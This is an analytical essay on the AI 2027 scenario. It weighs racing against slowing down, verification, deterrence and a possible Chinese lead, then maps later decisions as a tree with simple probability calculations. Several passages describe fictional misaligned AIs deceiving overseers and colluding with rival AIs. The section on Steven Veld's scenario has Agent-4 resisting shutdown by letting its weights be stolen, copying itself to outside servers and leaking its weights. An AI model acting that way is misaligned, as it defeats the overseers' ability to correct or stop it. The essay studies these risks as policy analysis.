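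Now suppose that if the country is careful, the first superintelligence has a 60% chance of being loyal. Care is then worth 0.6 × 55 = 33, and speed is better only if the chance of loyalty at full speed is above 33/85, or about 39%. So the country gains by racing if haste lowers the chance from 60% to 50%, but racing is a mistake even by its own selfish standards if haste lowers the chance to 35%. For someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disloyal AI, the 40 becomes 0, and racing is better whenever the chance of loyalty at full speed is above 20%. Much of the disagreement about racing could come from different judgments about how much danger haste adds and how bad it would be to lose.

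In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI is dangerous, and OpenBrain's leaders presumably die with nearly everyone else. They race even though it doesn't serve their own interests. Grace's argument doesn't supply a third option, but it removes a common reason for ruling out a slowdown.

Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but military AI capabilities keep accumulating with no endpoint. They also think that a leader who speeds up tends to make its rivals speed up too. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, which was enough to show competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has documented Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models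 on the outputs. Believing in a race can also create one if each country sees the other's investment as a threat.

These examples fit the AI industry of recent years better than they fit the last months of AI 2027. Most of the leaks in them happen because a company publishes its methods or sells access to its models. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, and the government catches the last Chinese spy in August 2027. Espionage helps China until then, as Arbel and Tokson would expect, but afterward DeepCent has to train its own models.

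Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement might give someone a lasting lead, but they doubt it will, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity will set limits. Anthropic's data so far show little sign of diminishing returns or such limits. The company wrote that every capability it could measure was still on the same curve, which had not flattened. The curve could flatten later, but that might not help a rival if the leader used its advantage first.

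Arbel and Tokson have a better reply, which is that the only lasting way to win is to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission, and that politicians who want this should admit it. OpenBrain's committee comes close to admitting it in the race ending, when it is jubilant at the prospect of "a decisive victory in the arms race". If this is what winning means, the public ought to know before anyone rules out the alternatives.

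### Options in between

A company can race and be careful at once by using part of its lead for safety and keeping the rest. The slowdown ending is a version of this, in which the President adds to OpenBrain's lead by giving it other companies' chips. But this approach requires a lead, and in the close race that Lifland now thinks more likely, the lead may be only a few weeks.

Developers could also promise to slow down on condition that the others do, with some way of checking. This is a third option, because a developer that makes the promise commits only to matching the others. According to Anthropic, several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

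An appendix to the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending describes ways to check compliance. The simplest is to have inspectors confirm that the chips are switched off. A country that hid a cluster with 5% of its former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, though over the years the country that cheated better would gain an advantage. Another method is to fit the chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are computing. Permitted work could then continue in the large datacentres, and small secret ones would struggle to keep up.

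In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir considers a conditional slowdown the strongest proposal for a pause but expects it to fail. He doubts that Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead, or that Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't confirm. Inspectors can examine a centrifuge, but AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and talent spread across the economy. He adds that within a year of Washington restricting exports of advanced chips, a Chinese manufacturer was making the kind of chips the restrictions were meant to block.

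China never agreed to the chip restrictions, so they are weak evidence of what inspectors could find if both countries let them in. Amir's point about trust is harder to answer. Amir and Anthropic both argue that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues could inherit the lead. Earlier verification regimes took decades to build. AI 2027 also treats politics as the main obstacle, yet the same team recommends a verified deal in AI 2040.

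That deal also shows how loosely people can use the word "slow", since those living through it would hardly feel that the world had slowed down. Axios reported that several companies in several countries would keep scaling up their AIs, but slowly and safely. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, note that it would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year".

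Deterrence is another alternative to racing or slowing down, and it relies on threats instead of trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of it called mutual assured AI malfunction. Under this arrangement, a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, if those fail, by attacking its datacentres. If the threat is credible, states are afraid to race even though none has agreed to slow down.

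The events of AI 2027 suggest two difficulties with threatening sabotage. By December of the slowdown ending, both sides have such good security that neither can do much with cyberattacks, which leaves physical strikes on a nuclear power. Each side also has to know how far the other has got, and when a company makes a year's algorithmic progress every week, a spy's report from a month ago is badly out of date. Arbel and Tokson also warn that a country which fears a superweapon might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent that by stopping the superweapon early, but it could equally start the war if the two sides disagree about what would justify sabotage.

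Amir prefers limits that need neither trust nor threats, such as a rule that a human must authorise any lethal use of force, and direct lines between the major powers for when an automated system raises an alarm. A country could adopt both and still race, so speed and restraint are compatible here too. Amir thinks every military would want the rule on lethal force for its own sake, because a weapon that escalates without permission endangers its owner first. The evidence so far is against him, since both Russia and Ukraine, according to Arbel and Tokson, use drones that can pick and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Direct lines seem more promising, though neither measure would deal with an AI like Agent-4.

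### Speed and restraint in 2026

Companies can also develop a model quickly and release it slowly. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too powerful to release publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. Anthropic first gave access to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. In the first weeks of this programme, Project Glasswing, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reports that the difficulty then became patching them fast enough.

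The restriction slowed the model's spread but not Anthropic's research. In March 2026, the company polled 130 of its research staff, who were already using Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Staged release is a sensible protection against hackers, but it would have done nothing about Agent-4, which is dangerous because of what it does inside the company before the public has heard of it.

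On 4 June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI work. It said it expected to slow its own work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that it could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which developer was ahead. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company was asking for a way to pause while teaching its AI to build itself. Those positions are consistent if the promise to slow down is conditional. But a conditional promise requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody can verify that the condition holds, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. Its offer to help build the means of verification is better evidence, if it follows through.

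The American government was also less single-minded about outrunning China than its talk of winning suggests. In May it signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from innovation without guardrails. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone.

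OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki voiced the same worry in September, as the company released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards (The Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

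The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

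These policies all combine fast development with some restraint, so racing and slowing down don't exclude each other as policies. Someone who thinks the choice is binary could answer that the race ending also includes restraint, in the form of quick fixes that fail to change Agent-4. On this view, an audit is a real alternative to racing only if a bad result makes the company stop. An outside auditor might well notice something that the company's own staff had explained away, but under a voluntary accord, the company could read the auditor's report, see how close its rivals were, and keep using the model.

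## Outcomes that neither ending shows

Even if OpenBrain could only race or slow down, the committee's vote wouldn't settle which country leads, how many companies are close behind, how fast AI improves or whether a war breaks out. AI 2027 makes much the same assumptions about these in both endings. So besides the two missing cells of the grid, where people slow down and lose control or race and keep it, the scenario leaves out futures in which these assumptions are different. Some of these futures should change a reader's mind about what OpenBrain or the government ought to do. Others change the dates and details but leave the advice much the same.

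### A Chinese lead

People who want America to race mostly fear that China will get superintelligence first, which happens in neither ending. In *LessDoom*, a response posted the day after AI 2027 came out, a blogger who broadly accepts its dates calls this the main drawback of an American slowdown. The blogger argues that anyone serious about America slowing down alone should write out the scenario in which Chinese labs win. The slowdown ending comes closest to that scenario in December 2027, when DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain, but OpenBrain has half the world's AI computing power by then and is ahead again by February.

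DeepCent's AI is also misaligned in both endings, so readers never see what the Chinese government would do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. *se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that this is suspiciously convenient, because if only American AI can turn out aligned, caring about safety becomes equivalent to wanting America to win. A more innocent explanation is that DeepCent never slows down, and in this story a company that doesn't slow down gets a misaligned AI. Even if that is the reason, the scenario still presents the two goals to readers as equivalent.

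A commenter on *LessDoom* disputed the objection from several directions. It helps to write the cost of losing to China as a product:

cost = *d* × *q* × *g*

Here *d* is how much an American slowdown raises the chance that China builds superintelligence first, *q* is the chance that the first superintelligence obeys its makers (assumed to be the same in both countries), and *g* is how much worse an obedient Chinese superintelligence would be than an obedient American one. With invented values of 0.3, 0.5 and 60 points out of 100, the expected loss from the slowdown is 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 points. A supporter of the slowdown has to show that it gains more than 9 points in safety, or that one of the three numbers is smaller.

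The commenter argues for lower values of all three. On *d*, the commenter argues that speeding up makes a rival speed up too, and that slowing down lets the rival slow. The two countries might also sign a treaty, and Chinese leaders seem more worried about AI's dangers than eager to race. On *q*, the commenter argues that a misaligned AI would kill everyone whichever country built it. On *g*, the commenter is about 50/50 on whether China would do more harm with superintelligence than America, and adds that American control before 2029 means control by the Trump administration.

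The point about misalignment seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on any view of Chinese politics. If *q* is 0.1, the loss falls from 9 points to 1.8. But the point won't persuade people who expect alignment to go well, because they would put *q* close to 1, which makes the loss close to 18 points.

In AI 2027, DeepCent carries on while OpenBrain holds back, but the claim that China might slow down too may fit the real world a little better than it fits the scenario. In the scenario's "China Wakes Up" chapter, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says this doesn't seem to have happened, though the team are not China experts. The same update puts Chinese models about four months behind on a combined benchmark and says the true gap is probably larger. Kyle Chan, in written testimony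 to a House committee, likewise put the gap at several months or more. China may be able to stay that close without racing very hard.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why the scenario keeps America ahead, and its argument is almost entirely about chips. In 2024 America had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China about 15%, but American companies split theirs among many projects. If China put 10% of the world's computing power into a single project and the leading American company had 15–20%, America would have only a modest lead, which the team estimates at three to six months. China's larger supply of researchers wouldn't make up the difference. In the team's model, AIs enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold but speed up progress only about 25 times, because there aren't enough chips to run the experiments.

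This argument holds only for a limited time, as the team acknowledges. If export controls stay leaky, the team expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, and it agrees that China would be in a strong position if AI took off in the 2030s. Yet by November 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. The team's forecasts have moved slightly earlier since then, but someone who accepts both the chip argument and dates anywhere near these should give a Chinese lead much more weight than it gets in either ending.

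This omission changes the advice. A reader who wants OpenBrain to slow down alone must either accept some chance of a Chinese lead or find a way to make China slow down too. The team favored the second option in 2025, when it wrote that it would be happiest if both countries stopped racing and agreed on an international framework. A two-branch scenario can show a Chinese lead if its writers choose to vary who leads. Anthropic has published a pair of scenarios for 2028 that focus on this question. In one of them, China catches up with America or overtakes it, and authoritarian governments use the best models for automated repression.

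### Several companies and several AIs

In AI 2027, the other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain and matter little until the President makes them sell their computing power. In April 2025, by contrast, *LessDoom* counted four companies with roughly equal models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The AI Futures Project answered this sort of objection by arguing that most industries have a technological leader, and that a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability during an intelligence explosion.

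Gatlen, who wrote a long response to the scenario, noticed that if a small lead leaves everyone else far behind, DeepCent should be out of contention too, yet it stays about two months behind for most of 2027. In the story, DeepCent keeps up because it stole Agent-2 and has nearly all of China's computing power. But American rivals can keep up legally by studying the models OpenBrain releases, reading its papers and hiring its staff, and there are only so many elite researchers any one company can hire.

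Kokotajlo conceded part of this soon after publication. He said he had come to think over the previous six months that the race was closer than he had believed, and that this counted against AI 2027's single leader. He still thought one leader was a reasonable guess. He reasoned that if the companies were level because OpenAI had faltered, one company would probably be a couple of months ahead again in a few years. That had not happened by January 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* described several companies "jockeying for the lead". The scenario, by Steven Veld, gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind.

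In a race this close, the Oversight Committee can vote to slow down and achieve very little. OpenBrain leads by only one month, and if slowing down uses up that lead, NeuroMorph or Elaris Labs moves ahead with an AI that the committee has never examined. The slowdown ending avoids this by giving OpenBrain its rivals' chips. Gatlen doubts that any government would do this, because Google, Meta and Elon Musk have too much political influence to let it favour one competitor. If this is right, it matters more who could make all the companies slow down together than what OpenBrain's committee decides.

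More companies would also change the race ending. *LessDoom* lists four conditions for Agent-4's plot to work: all the AIs are identical, they share a memory that people can't read, they all work on the same problem, and nobody else has an AI of the same generation. If five companies have comparable AIs, one that wants to take over must either hide its plans from the other four or persuade them to help. The blogger recommends building AIs that differ on purpose, with some trained to look for deception and report it to people. This is worth trying, but its value depends on whether the AIs would rather report one another than make a deal, and Lifland thinks they could probably make one.

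The race ending depends on such a deal, in which Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI agree to build a joint successor. Gatlen finds this implausible because Agent-5 is far more capable, so DeepCent's AI couldn't check that the successor would serve them both. Combining their values might also take so long that people become suspicious or somebody builds a better model first.

Gatlen suggests that a lottery would suit the two AIs better. Suppose that a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40% of the time and DeepCent's AI 10%. If they instead agreed to delete one of themselves by a random draw that gave Agent-5 an 80% chance of surviving and DeepCent's AI 20%, each would double its chance of survival. But someone has to make sure that the loser is deleted, and Gatlen admits that no third party is strong enough to do it. If AIs can't solve problems like this, the race ending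 might finish with a war between the two AIs instead of a treaty. The ending would be very different, but it's hard to see why people would do better in it, so this change mostly adds detail.

Gatlen's doubts about Agent-4 matter more. Agent-4 has about a month to build a successor that shares its goals, and Gatlen puts the chance that it could at about 7%. If Agent-4 isn't satisfied with the result, Gatlen thinks it would probably stall, with a 58% chance of a delay of three months or more. Gatlen makes clear that these numbers are intuitions, so the decimals in the original don't make them precise. But the slowdown ending delays superintelligence by only about four months, so if Gatlen is right, an AI protecting its own interests could slow the race by nearly as much as the committee's vote does. People might not benefit, since Agent-4 would use the time to align its successor with itself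 rather than with them.

AI 2027 also gives other governments little influence. American allies learn from the press that they have been seeing obsolete models, and they can only hold summits and demand a pause. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* calls this "a Bay Area bubble view" and expects other countries to know much more, because companies have to sell their models to pay for research. The reviewer also doubts that a committee would be jubilant at the prospect of a decisive American victory. Great powers usually fear anything that might undermine deterrence, including a rival's belief that it is about to lose. If the reviewer is right, a deal could have more support than AI 2027 allows, although frightened governments could also respond in other ways.

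### Slower or more ordinary change

Neither ending shows what happens if nothing like Agent-4 exists in October 2027 and the vote never takes place. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a version of this slower outcome in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in the same month as AI 2027. They expect AI to change the world about as much, and about as gradually, as electricity or the internet did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt a technology even when it works.

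In November 2025, they and three of AI 2027's authors (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft. Earlier that year, Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor had looked for strong disagreements about the near term at a two-day workshop and were surprised to find none.

The agreement depends on what both teams call "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, as each task it takes over leaves another as the bottleneck. They also think that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They expect that it probably won't arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agrees "only barely". And they all think AIs might still be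 failing at some mundane jobs at the end of 2029, such as reliably booking a flight on an ordinary website.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI 2027 about how strong AGI could come about. They don't think a company can build it in a lab. They think AIs will have to learn from use in the real world, which limits the speed of progress. They also expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least fifty years. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AIs automate AI research, whether or not the rest of the economy has caught up.

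In an intermediate outcome, AIs take over much of AI research and speed it up, but not explosively. The AI Futures Project estimated that people working without AI would need about a hundred years to get from automated coding to superintelligence, and that AI would cut this to about one. Steve Newman objected that such a speed-up requires every part of the work to go faster. If some fraction *b* of it can't be accelerated, the work would take at least 100*b* years, so 5% would mean at least five years. The team endorsed a reply by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that once AIs are better than the best people at every research task, no task remains that only people can do, so the only bottleneck worth worrying about is computing power.

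The Inference reviewer has this bottleneck in mind. AI researchers already have more ideas than they have chips to test them on, so adding perfect programmers would mostly leave more ideas waiting to be tested. The reviewer expects automated coders to speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 3, whereas Agent-3 speeds it up by a factor of 4 in AI 2027. This difference looks small at this stage but compounds, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

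The AI 2027 team has been checking its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. A note they added in July raised the figure to about 75%, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes sixteen months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures one counts and how one combines them.

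AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Someone who thinks AI will do well on benchmarks but struggle to find customers would have expected the opposite. AI's speedup of AI research, the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

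These grades are evidence against a general stagnation. They are weak evidence on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because both teams expected similar things for these years. The scenario's curve bends upwards when AIs take over research, and we can't tell from grades for 2025 and 2026 whether the real curve will too. The grades do show that AI 2027 was too fast, by months or a few years so far. A vote like the scenario's in October 2027 would be just as important in 2029.

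Some of the advice still holds if change stays ordinary. Both teams want independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, and they want to keep AIs from running critical systems on their own. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that other safeguards can manage AI even if alignment remains imperfect, while AI 2027 expects those safeguards to fail against AIs much smarter than people. A government could reasonably put most of its effort into safeguards and into spreading AI's benefits if it was sure of ordinary change, but not if it took AI 2027 seriously.

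### Wars, crashes and elections

AI 2027 has no stock market crash, and China doesn't invade Taiwan in either ending. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitz, keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war escalates in 2025 and OpenBrain's stock falls. Public protests and conflict over Taiwan follow, and together these events delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The "optimistic" in the title is partly a joke, since much of what happens is horrific.

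The AI Futures Project answered that this could happen, but that each shock was too unlikely by itself to go into the story. The same problem applies to the wild events that Lifland thought the team should have included more of. In the team's illustration, a crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The actual figure is somewhat lower because they aren't independent; a war over Taiwan, for example, would almost certainly crash the market. The answer is honest, but it means that the team expected something important to happen that its story left out.

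A story with two endings can't easily cover shocks such as a war. One vote and three possible shocks give 2 × 2³ = 16 combinations, and both of AI 2027's endings belong to the case in which no shock occurs, which has a probability of only about 34% on the illustrative figures. If AI 2027 had put a war in one ending and not the other, readers couldn't have told whether the war or the vote caused the difference. If it had put the same war in both, readers would have learned what the vote does during a war but not in peacetime. Leaving the shocks out of both endings was probably the best choice for a story about one decision, but it makes the decision look more important than it would be among everything else that might happen.

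Not every shock needs its own branch in the scenario. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could make an advanced AI datacentre 15–17% more expensive. The AI Futures Project pointed out that the computing power behind the largest models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, companies would make up for a 17% loss in about six weeks. The team thought a full recession might matter more, but would still only take a fixed percentage off an exponential trend. The tariffs give a reader who already wanted OpenBrain to slow down no reason to change that view.

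A war over Taiwan would make a treaty with China much harder to get. A blockade would also hit the United States, the leader in AI, hardest, because the island's chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80% of America's AI chips in the scenario. That might remove the advantage that the slowdown ending depends on. Chinese hawks in AI 2027 want to move against Taiwan because they are losing the AI race, so racing harder could help cause the war. Anyone who advises the committee to race ought to count that risk, though the race ending gives them no reason to.

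The pace of progress also determines who will be in office at the time of the vote. In the scenario, the vote happens in October 2027, thirty months after AI 2027's publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would happen after forty months, in August 2028, during a presidential campaign. At 65%, it would happen in February 2029, in the first weeks of a new administration. This estimate is crude, since politics doesn't slow down in proportion to AI, but the President in the story makes several of the most important choices, and a different president might make them differently. Gatlen also expects the 2028 election to matter in ways that the scenario doesn't cover. If the vote comes later, it may be more useful to persuade the candidates than the people now in the White House.

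The team's more recent forecasts deliberately leave out wars, recessions and laws. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they now describe what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without any government intervention to slow it down. This makes them clearer as forecasts of the technology, but anyone who wants to know what will actually happen has to account for those factors separately.

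The AI Futures Project can fairly answer that it explored other branches and invited readers to write more, and it says at the fork that it isn't particularly attached to this scenario. Its *About Us* page links to an alternate branch by David Abecassis. Other groups have covered a wider range from the start. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, for example, has five scenarios that run from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Some of the missing outcomes had already come up in the AI Futures Project's own tabletop exercises, where it reports that Taiwan is sometimes invaded and a few games have ended in a third world war. But this information is on the *About Us* page, so readers who go straight from the fork to an ending won't see it.

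## One vote or a chain of decisions

People in AI 2027 make important decisions before and after the committee's vote in October 2027. Readers get to choose only at the vote, though, so they could easily conclude that everything depends on it. The table lists the main decisions in the AI Futures Project's text. Where the text gives no alternative to a decision, the last column has an obvious one.

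| When | Who decides | What they do | What they could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2027 | US President | Leaves OpenBrain in private hands, with stricter security | Nationalise it |
| Mar 2027 | OpenBrain | Lets Agent-3 think in strings of numbers | Keep its reasoning in English |
| Jul 2027 | US President | Sides with OpenBrain when its rivals want rules to slow it down | Regulate |
| Aug 2027 | US government | Lets Chinese overtures on arms control go nowhere | Start talks |
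| Sep 2027 | OpenBrain | Trusts Agent-4 with its cybersecurity and much of its daily work | Rely on people and weaker AIs |
| Oct 2027 | Oversight Committee | Votes 6–4 to race or to slow down | Vote the other way |
| Race, Nov 2027 | OpenBrain | Puts Agent-5 to work inside the company | Hold it back |
| Race, Nov 2027 | OpenBrain | Gives Agent-5 more autonomy | Keep it on a short leash |
| Race, Nov 2027 | US President | Refuses China's offer of a pause treaty | Negotiate |
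| Race, 2028 | OpenBrain, presumably | Releases Agent-5 to the public | Keep it in-house |
| Slowdown, Oct 2027 | OpenBrain | Shuts Agent-4 down | Keep using it under restraint |
| Slowdown, Nov 2027 | US President | Makes rivals sell OpenBrain their computing power | Leave the rivals alone |
| Slowdown, Dec 2027 | US and Chinese governments | "Nothing" | Go to war, pause, merge their projects or set up a regulator |
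| Slowdown, Jan 2028 | Chinese government | Orders DeepCent to press on | Slow down and fall further behind |
| Slowdown, Feb 2028 | US President | Races hard | Keep the AIs bottled up, or make a deal |
| Slowdown, Apr 2028 | OpenBrain | Refuses its researchers more time | Wait |
| Slowdown, Jun 2028 | Chinese government | Won't let Americans examine its AI's weights | Let them look |

The President makes five of these seventeen decisions and OpenBrain makes seven. The Oversight Committee makes only one by itself, though it has a say in some of the others. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's leaders make the later decision to shut down Agent-4.

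### How the committee got into its dilemma

In October 2027 the committee can keep using a suspect AI or risk losing the lead to China. Earlier decisions created both sides of this dilemma.

The AI is hard to check partly because, in March, OpenBrain let Agent-3 reason in a form that people can't read. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still thought in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". So the March decision, rather than the October vote, may be the most important in the story. Nobody votes on it, and it looks like an ordinary engineering choice because the new method makes the AI more capable.

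The lead is precarious because China stole Agent-2 in February. China's decision to steal it also helped to put the misaligned Agent-4 in charge of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, because by September the company is so worried about Chinese infiltration that it gives the job to its best hacker.

In August, the characters have two chances to change course. China and some American diplomats are interested in an arms control treaty, but the White House prefers to try to increase America's lead. American officials and OpenBrain also agree to have an emergency shutdown system for any datacentre where someone detects something suspicious. In September OpenBrain's own tests detect something very suspicious, but the story never mentions the system again.

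If either of these had gone differently, the committee might have faced an easier choice or none at all. It's hard to say how much easier, because a treaty signed in August could have collapsed by October, and a company that kept its AI's reasoning readable might have fallen behind one that didn't.

### The decisions as a tree

In a decision tree, each branching point is a choice and each endpoint is an outcome. The tree below uses twelve of the decisions from the table. A question mark means AI 2027 doesn't describe that path.

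```
Aug 2027  US government: take up China's overtures?
├─ yes → ?
└─ no
   Sep 2027  OpenBrain: trust Agent-4 with security?
   ├─ no → ?
   └─ yes
      Oct 2027  Oversight Committee: race or slow down?
      │
      ├─ RACE
      │  Nov 2027  OpenBrain: use Agent-5 internally?
      │  ├─ no → ?
      │  └─ yes
      │     Nov 2027  OpenBrain: give it more autonomy?
      │     ├─ no → ?
      │     └─ yes
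      │        Nov 2027  President: accept a pause treaty?
      │        ├─ yes → ?
      │        └─ no
      │           (Dec 2027: probably the last month of control)
      │           2028  OpenBrain: release Agent-5 to the public?
      │           ├─ no → ?
      │           └─ yes → race ending
      │
      └─ SLOW DOWN
         Nov 2027  President: take rivals' computing power?
         ├─ no → ?
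         └─ yes
            Dec 2027  US and China: war, pause, merger, regulator?
            ├─ any of these → ?
            └─ "Nothing"
               Jan 2028  China: order DeepCent to press on?
               ├─ no → ?
               └─ yes
                  Feb 2028  President: which strategy?
                  ├─ keep the AIs bottled up → ?
                  ├─ make a deal → ?
                  └─ race hard
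                     Apr 2028  OpenBrain: allow more time?
                     ├─ yes → ?
                     └─ no → slowdown ending
```

The tree has fourteen endings, and AI 2027 describes two of them. That is reasonable, since nobody could write fourteen stories in this much detail. But a fork shows only the October line and the two written endings, so it hides the other points where people could have chosen differently.

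In the race ending, the United States could still have stopped racing in November by negotiating over China's offer of a pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Someone who voted to race in October because China was close behind could consistently have supported a treaty in November, because it would have stopped China too.

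The slowdown ending has similar chances to turn back, but turning back there means becoming reckless again. The President does so in February 2028, when he chooses to race even though Safer-3, the AI that sets out his three strategies, still has some doubt about whether people might lose control of its successors. Safer-3 thinks it could reduce that risk with more room to be cautious.

Because several people and governments make these choices, game theorists would call the diagram a game tree and work backward from the last decision. To judge the October vote, a committee member would ask what OpenBrain will probably do in April 2028, then what the President will do in February if he expects that, and so on back to October. The committee can choose only which decisions come next, not the ending, and other people will make most of those decisions.

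The decision-makers also react to one another. The President's transfer of computing power to OpenBrain frightens China into wanting a mutual slowdown. When the talks produce nothing, the Chinese government suspects that its own AI is misaligned, but thinks it can't risk slowing down alone. It tells DeepCent, which has even less expertise than OpenBrain had in August, to use an alignment method that seems good to everyone in the room. The method fails. In April OpenBrain refuses to give its researchers more time because DeepCent is still close behind, which is partly a result of the failed talks in December.

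AIs make decisions too. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario by Steven Veld, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain might shut it down and plans for this in September 2027, before anyone has decided anything. It works on OpenBrain's cybersecurity and uses that position to let the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed. In late October the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy. By then Agent-4 has allied with DeepCent's AI, and it soon copies itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world. In early November it leaks its weights publicly and offers to help the leaders of several dozen countries.

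The President in Veld's scenario makes roughly the decision that the worried researchers wanted in AI 2027, but it doesn't settle the outcome. The team wrote the scenario because they found it plausible that an AI like Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight", though a story isn't evidence that a real AI would escape. If they are right, the tree needs a branch for what Agent-4 does right after the vote, and perhaps another before it.

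### How the chances combine

Suppose, as an invented example, that five more decisions follow a vote to slow down. Each goes well with probability 0.8, and people keep control only if all five do. The chance of that is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Each decision-maker in this example is fairly reliable, yet people lose control about two times in three. In MIRI's critique, Max Harms complained of several miracles in the slowdown ending. The whole sequence can be unlikely even if no single step would be a miracle.

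The example is harsh in one respect, because it treats every mistake as fatal. The authors of AI 2027 don't endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending, and people in it keep control anyway. If people could survive any one bad decision out of five, their chance would be

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.74

Whether the world can absorb a mistake therefore matters about as much as how often people make them.

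A sequence of decisions can also be good news. Suppose that the committee votes to race, but that people get three later chances to stop, and take each one with probability 0.2. The chance that they take at least one is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

So a decision to stop would follow a vote to race about half the time, even though stopping is unlikely on any one occasion. Three chances to stop is a reasonable number for the race ending, since OpenBrain and the President make three such decisions in November.

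These calculations assume that the decisions are independent, so knowing how one turned out doesn't help predict the others. Real decisions usually aren't independent, because the same people make several of them under the same pressures. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the people in charge are careful, in which case each of the five decisions goes well with probability 0.95, and a 50% chance that they are careless, in which case the probability is 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all five go well rises from 0.33 to 0.44. If careful people take each chance to stop with probability 0.35 and careless people with probability 0.05, the average is still 0.2, but the chance that someone stops falls from 0.49 to 0.43. If the decisions always went the same way, the chance that all five go well would be 0.8 and the chance that someone stops would be 0.2.

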